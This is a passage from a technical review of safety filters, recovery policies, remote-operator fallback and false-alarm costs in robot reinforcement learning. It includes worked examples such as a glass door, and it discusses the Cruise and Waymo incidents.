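Raising the estimate changes the least, because the robot keeps its usual filter. Ju and colleagues do this for a simulated four-legged robot with five critics. Each critic predicts the probability that the robot will stay on its feet over a fixed horizon, and the filter uses the average of the two lowest predictions. At the glass door, the five critics' probabilities of staying safe average 0.76, but the two lowest, 0.35 and 0.60, average 0.475, below the safety margin of 0.5 that Ju and colleagues use.

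The filter then changes the proposed action $a_0$ to stop the predicted safety from falling too fast. If $g$ is the slope of the predicted safety with respect to the action, and $d$ is the amount by which the proposed action misses this requirement, the new action is

$$a=a_0+\frac{d}{\lVert g\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\,g$$

where $\sigma$ is the critics' spread and $\lambda$ is 1,000. A larger spread therefore makes the correction smaller. Disagreement lowers the pessimistic average, so the filter is more likely to act, but it also weakens what the filter does. With a spread of 0.3, the correction shrinks by less than 1 per cent if the slope is 0.1, but by almost half if the slope is 0.01. A weaker correction may be sensible, since the slope is probably unreliable where the critics disagree. But a designer who expects disagreement to tighten the filter will get partly the opposite.

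On flat ground, the critic detected falls an average of 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with 12 steps for an earlier fall predictor. With the same kind of pushes on uneven ground, which was missing from its training, the critic rated 18 per cent of unsafe episodes as safe, up from 8 per cent. The robot fell less often with the complete filter than with a rival filter or none. Ju and colleagues did not test the filter without the ensemble, so it is unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributed.

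### Slowing down and stopping

Slowing down works for a small quadrotor that can tolerate gentle collisions, but less well for a legged robot that needs momentum to keep its balance. Blocking actions can fail even at walking pace. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) discusses the freezing robot problem, in which a planner in a crowd classes every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Caution reduces performance well before the robot freezes. In one experiment the paper cites, performance fell by a factor of three at crowd densities where a robot in another experiment was still moving.

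*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes some robot freezing to an "uncertainty explosion", in which cautious predictions for all the pedestrians together cover every gap. Forcing a path through the crowd would end the freeze but is often dangerous. Even with perfect predictions of each person's path, a planner can freeze if it ignores how people make way for a robot.

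### Recovery policies that fail

Handing control to a recovery policy makes sense only if the policy fails less often than the robot would come to harm by carrying on. This is hard to achieve when most flags are false. In the earlier example, about 1.8 per cent of the detector's flags were correct. Even if every unlearned state led to a crash and every learned state were safe, a recovery policy that failed in more than about 1.8 per cent of handovers would cause more crashes than ignoring the flags.

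Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, measured how often recovery fails on three simulated robots. Their recovery policies took over whenever a robot strayed too far from its upright stance, so the trigger was a measured distance and not an uncertainty. They replayed these policies from the states in which they had taken over. On two of the robots, 97 to 100 per cent of recoveries succeeded, but on the four-legged Ant only 70 to 91 per cent did. The table gives the average number of falls in training for an agent with no recovery policy and for an adapted version of Recovery RL:

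| Robot | No recovery policy | Adapted Recovery RL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 1,298 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 1,753 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 51,987 |

Where recovery was reliable, it prevented most of the falls. But on Ant, the agent with a recovery policy fell more often than the one without. Daneshmand and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent keeps entering unsafe states, recovery keeps failing, and the agent never learns to avoid those states. Their own method, which trains the task policy to copy actions only from successful recoveries, had 866 falls on Ant. On a fourth robot, the worst recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as having none.

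One recommendation is to measure a recovery policy's success rate before using it and to reject weak policies. This is good advice for states that designers can reproduce in a simulator. But an uncertainty flag triggers the recovery policy in states that nobody anticipated, where no measured success rate applies.

A fallback can also act on the same mistake as the main controller. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) describes a driverless car that ran over a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its lane. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull out of the lane after side impacts. It moved off about 0.05 seconds later and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but standing still would have been safer here.

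Some designs check the fallback before the robot needs it. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that keeps a backup plan ready at every step. The plan uses only backup measurements and reaches a safe set of states within a fixed number of steps. The safety guarantee holds only if the monitor has not already missed a fault.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) allows an action only if its backup policy could very probably recover the system afterwards. Satisfying the safety limits doesn't guarantee recovery. In a cart-and-pole example, two starting states both satisfied the limits, but the backup policy could recover from only one. However, the check uses a learned dynamics model, whose training data may also lack some hazards, such as glass doors.

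### Two thresholds in SEVI

SEVI, the method of Shithil and Liu, hands over to a recovery policy on either of two signals. Its critic has an evidential head that predicts the logit of the temporal-difference target, and one pass gives both a risk $\hat Q_{\text{risk}}$ and an epistemic variance $\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}$. SEVI trains two such critics and uses the higher risk and the higher variance. The recovery policy replaces the proposed action if

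$$\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\ge\tau_{\text{risk}}\quad\text{or}\quad\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a)\ge\tau_{\text{epi}}$$

Both thresholds stay fixed while the robot learns. For the USB task, $\tau_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.65 and $\tau_{\text{epi}}$ is 0.45. With a discount of 0.99, the discounted risk exceeds $\tau_{\text{risk}}$ when a violation is certain to happen within 42 steps, or 4.2 seconds.

Formulas that add uncertainty to the predicted risk can miss an uncertain state if its predicted risk is low enough. The separate threshold on uncertainty avoids this problem. For example, a variance of 0.45 is a standard deviation of 0.67 in the logit. At a predicted risk of 0.02, adding three standard deviations raises the risk only to 0.13, but SEVI would still hand over control.

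For the USB task, the recovery policy learned from 200 recoveries that a person steered by remote control from states close to failure. Its training balances copying these actions against choosing actions with a low predicted risk, and does not use the uncertainty. This is a problem in the situations where SEVI most needs the policy. If the critic returns 0.02 at the glass door both for driving forward and for backing away, the predicted risk does not favor backing away, and the policy's action depends on what it copied from demonstrations that contain no glass doors. UNISafe treats uncertain transitions as failures, which gives its fallback policy an incentive to avoid them.

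### Detection under shift

Shithil and Liu compared SEVI with a critic that outputs only a risk, ten dropout passes and an ensemble of five critics. The table gives the share of unsafe runs that each detected and the share of safe runs in which it raised a false alarm:

| Test | Risk only | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB, familiar: detected | 58% | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| USB, familiar: false alarms | 19% | 21% | 25% | 14% |
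| USB, shifted: detected | 51% | 40% | 43% | 57% |
| USB, shifted: false alarms | 35% | 23% | 15% | 9% |
| Nut, shifted: detected | 38% | 55% | 34% | 48% |
| Nut, shifted: false alarms | 41% | 46% | 15% | 17% |

Dropout detected more unsafe runs than the other methods on the shifted nut task, but it also raised an alarm in nearly half of the safe runs, so it was barely better than chance. SEVI had the best balance between detections and false alarms in all the tests. Shithil and Liu ran this comparison on their own method, and another group might have tuned the ensemble better.

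On the USB task, the ensemble and SEVI raised fewer alarms in shifted conditions than in familiar ones, in both safe and unsafe runs. This counts against premise 1, because if uncertainty rises where data are missing, distracting objects and rearranged cables should produce more alarms. If half of all runs were unsafe, the ensemble's alarm rate would fall from 54 to 29 per cent and SEVI's from 48 to 33 per cent. Fewer false alarms are welcome, but SEVI also missed 43 per cent of the unsafe runs, in which neither threshold was reached.

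By a standard distance measure, the features of shifted runs were more than 8.5 units from the centre of the familiar ones, while familiar runs averaged about 1.2, so feature collapse does not explain these misses. The output head received features that reflected the change but did not produce enough uncertainty, and the evidential loss does nothing to prevent this.

In familiar conditions, the ensemble's AUROC was almost as high as SEVI's (0.88 against 0.92), but its calibration error was much larger (0.38 against 0.07). Dropout had an AUROC of 0.68 and a calibration error of 0.29. Under shift, the ensemble's AUROC was just as high, but it detected only about half as many unsafe runs, possibly because a threshold chosen on familiar runs was too high for the new conditions.

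SEVI's speed advantage mattered little in these tests. On the USB task, SEVI took 2.6 milliseconds per decision and the ensemble took 8.2, but the robot made only ten decisions per second, so either method had 100 milliseconds for each one.

### Risk, uncertainty or both

To find out whether the second threshold helps, Shithil and Liu let robots learn the tasks with different triggers but the same recovery policy. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run:

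| Trigger | Block-pulling | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 270 | 450 | 56 |
| Ordinary critic, risk | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| Evidential critic, risk | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| Evidential critic, risk or uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

Across the three tasks, triggering on either signal gave 23.5 per cent fewer unsafe events than triggering on risk alone, and 31.1 per cent fewer than triggering on uncertainty alone. Uncertainty alone therefore gave about 11 per cent more unsafe events than risk alone, so it can't replace a critic that is right about familiar dangers. The robots also learned the tasks better with both signals. On the USB task, the final success rate was 83 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for risk alone.

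This result has two limitations. First, the robots learned in ordinary conditions, and Shithil and Liu tested distribution shift separately, on recorded runs. Second, the versions with and without uncertainty probably differed in more than the extra trigger. On shifted USB runs, the risk-only version of SEVI raised false alarms in 36 per cent of safe runs, and the full version in 9 per cent. The full version raises an alarm when either trigger fires, so adding the second trigger can only add alarms. It must also have used a different risk threshold or differed in some other way, which may account for part of its advantage.

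### Asking a person

Designers of driverless cars often send the hard cases to people. According to Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist quoted in Fortune (2025), such cars generally stop when they are unsure and ask for remote help. This works only if the car can wait and somebody is free to answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights in one day but sometimes asked for confirmation first. A spike in these requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that many of the cars stopped at intersections, and warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or a fire.

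One unfamiliar event can overload remote operators by affecting a whole fleet at once. If 1,000 cars each send one request per hour and an operator needs 30 seconds to answer each one, nine operators can keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to ten requests per car per hour, the company needs 84 operators. With only nine, almost 9,000 requests are waiting after an hour. In the Cruise crash, even a delay of a few seconds was too long. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that remote operators connected when the car was already partway through pulling over.

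A robot could ask for help less often as it learns from the answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is safe. In its model, an agent receives a sequence of inputs and either acts on each one or asks a mentor. The agent's score is the probability that it gets through the entire sequence without a catastrophe. Small risks add up, since an agent that survives each step with probability 0.999 survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.37.

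They prove that in general an agent must keep asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Both the rate of asking and the extra danger can fall to zero if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule that is simple enough to learn, and if answers carry over between similar inputs. For a mentor who would take action $\pi^m(x)$ at input $x$, this second condition is

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

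where $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe and $L$ is a constant.

The glass door makes $L$ large. A mentor would drive on in the open corridor but stop at the door, where stopping is almost certainly safe and driving on would almost certainly cause a crash. If the two inputs are 0.01 apart, $L$ must be about 100. An answer for one image then keeps the added risk below 1 per cent only for images within 0.0001 of it, so the robot would have to ask about almost every new image. $L$ could be much smaller if the inputs were features that separate the door from the corridor, which the condition allows, rather than raw pixels.

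### The price of false alarms

An agent can avoid all danger by doing nothing. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou et al., 2025) tested safety critics on a simulated car that had to press the right button among hazards. In ten test runs on the harder version, a car with an ordinary safety critic incurred no safety costs but never completed the task. Two methods that penalise expected cost during training did the same in every run on the easier version. A comparison that counted only violations would have ranked these agents first.

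Their method, the Uncertain Safety Critic, tries to limit pessimism to places where the critic is uncertain. It starts from the conservative critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues and multiplies the pessimistic term in its loss by a weight that grows with the uncertainty. The weight is doubled for recorded steps with an above-average predicted cost. The uncertainty resembles the variance of a Bayesian head:

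$$u(s,a)=g^\top\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_ig_i^\top+\delta I\right)^{-1}g$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the critic's output with respect to its parameters, $g_i$ is the same gradient for the $i$-th of the $B$ recorded steps in the current training batch, and $\delta$ is a small constant. The weight is high for a step that differs from the rest of its batch. But the training program computes the weight only for recorded steps, so the pessimism extends to the glass door only if the network happens to generalise that way.

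The reported reduction in violations of about 40 per cent is relative to DDPG, an ordinary learning agent with no safety mechanism. The table gives the average cost per episode during training and the share of ten later test runs in which the car completed the task:

| Method | Easier task: cost | Easier task: completed | Harder task: cost | Harder task: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 9.50 | 90% | 10.30 | 100% |
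| Ordinary safety critic | 5.96 | 50% | 4.04 | 0% |
| Conservative safety critic | 5.57 | 70% | 6.49 | 80% |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.02 | 100% | 6.32 | 100% |

The new method's advantage over the other safety critics was that the car finished these tasks. It did not clearly reduce costs. On the easier task, the average cost was 15.9 per test run, against a limit of 5, although costs varied widely between runs.

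Even well-placed pessimism can become permanent. In the earlier Bayesian head example, the standard deviation at the glass door was 0.5. One recorded step there would lower it to 0.098, just below the flagging threshold of 0.1. But a robot that turns back at every flag never records that step, so its uncertainty at the door stays at 0.5 however long it drives elsewhere. The same happens at a harmless curtain, where the false alarm is never corrected because the robot stays away. A missed danger, by contrast, leads to a crash, which is recorded and can correct the critic.

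A falling number of interventions can hide persistent false alarms. SEVI overrode fewer actions as training on the USB task progressed, but its critic had learned from data recorded beforehand, so the decline doesn't show that the false alarms stopped. The task policy may have learned to avoid flagged actions, including harmless ones.

Bethell and colleagues note that regions with little data can stay over-penalised, and they add a correction to prevent this. It selects the most uncertain recorded steps and trains the critic towards a weighted average of the costs of their nearest well-known neighbours, with closer neighbours given more weight. If one neighbour has a cost of 0 at distance 1 and another a cost of 0.4 at distance 3, the target is 0.1. On the harder button task, the correction reduced the cost during training from 8.02 to 6.32. But it lowers the uncertainty without any new observation.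 For a recorded view of a glass door, the nearest neighbours would probably be views of the open corridor, with costs near 0, and the critic would learn to predict a low cost for the door with low uncertainty.

Simulation is a less risky way to gather missing data. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) postpone deployment when uncertainty is high. They train an ensemble of critics in simulation and measure its variance on a small dataset from the environment where the robot will be deployed. While the variance is above a threshold, they widen the range of simulated conditions, such as masses or friction, and train again.

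This scheme does not require a robot to act on a flag, but the dataset must already contain the relevant conditions and the simulator must be able to reproduce them. Another weakness is that training stops when the critics agree, which may happen either because they have learned about the new surroundings or because they have become alike.
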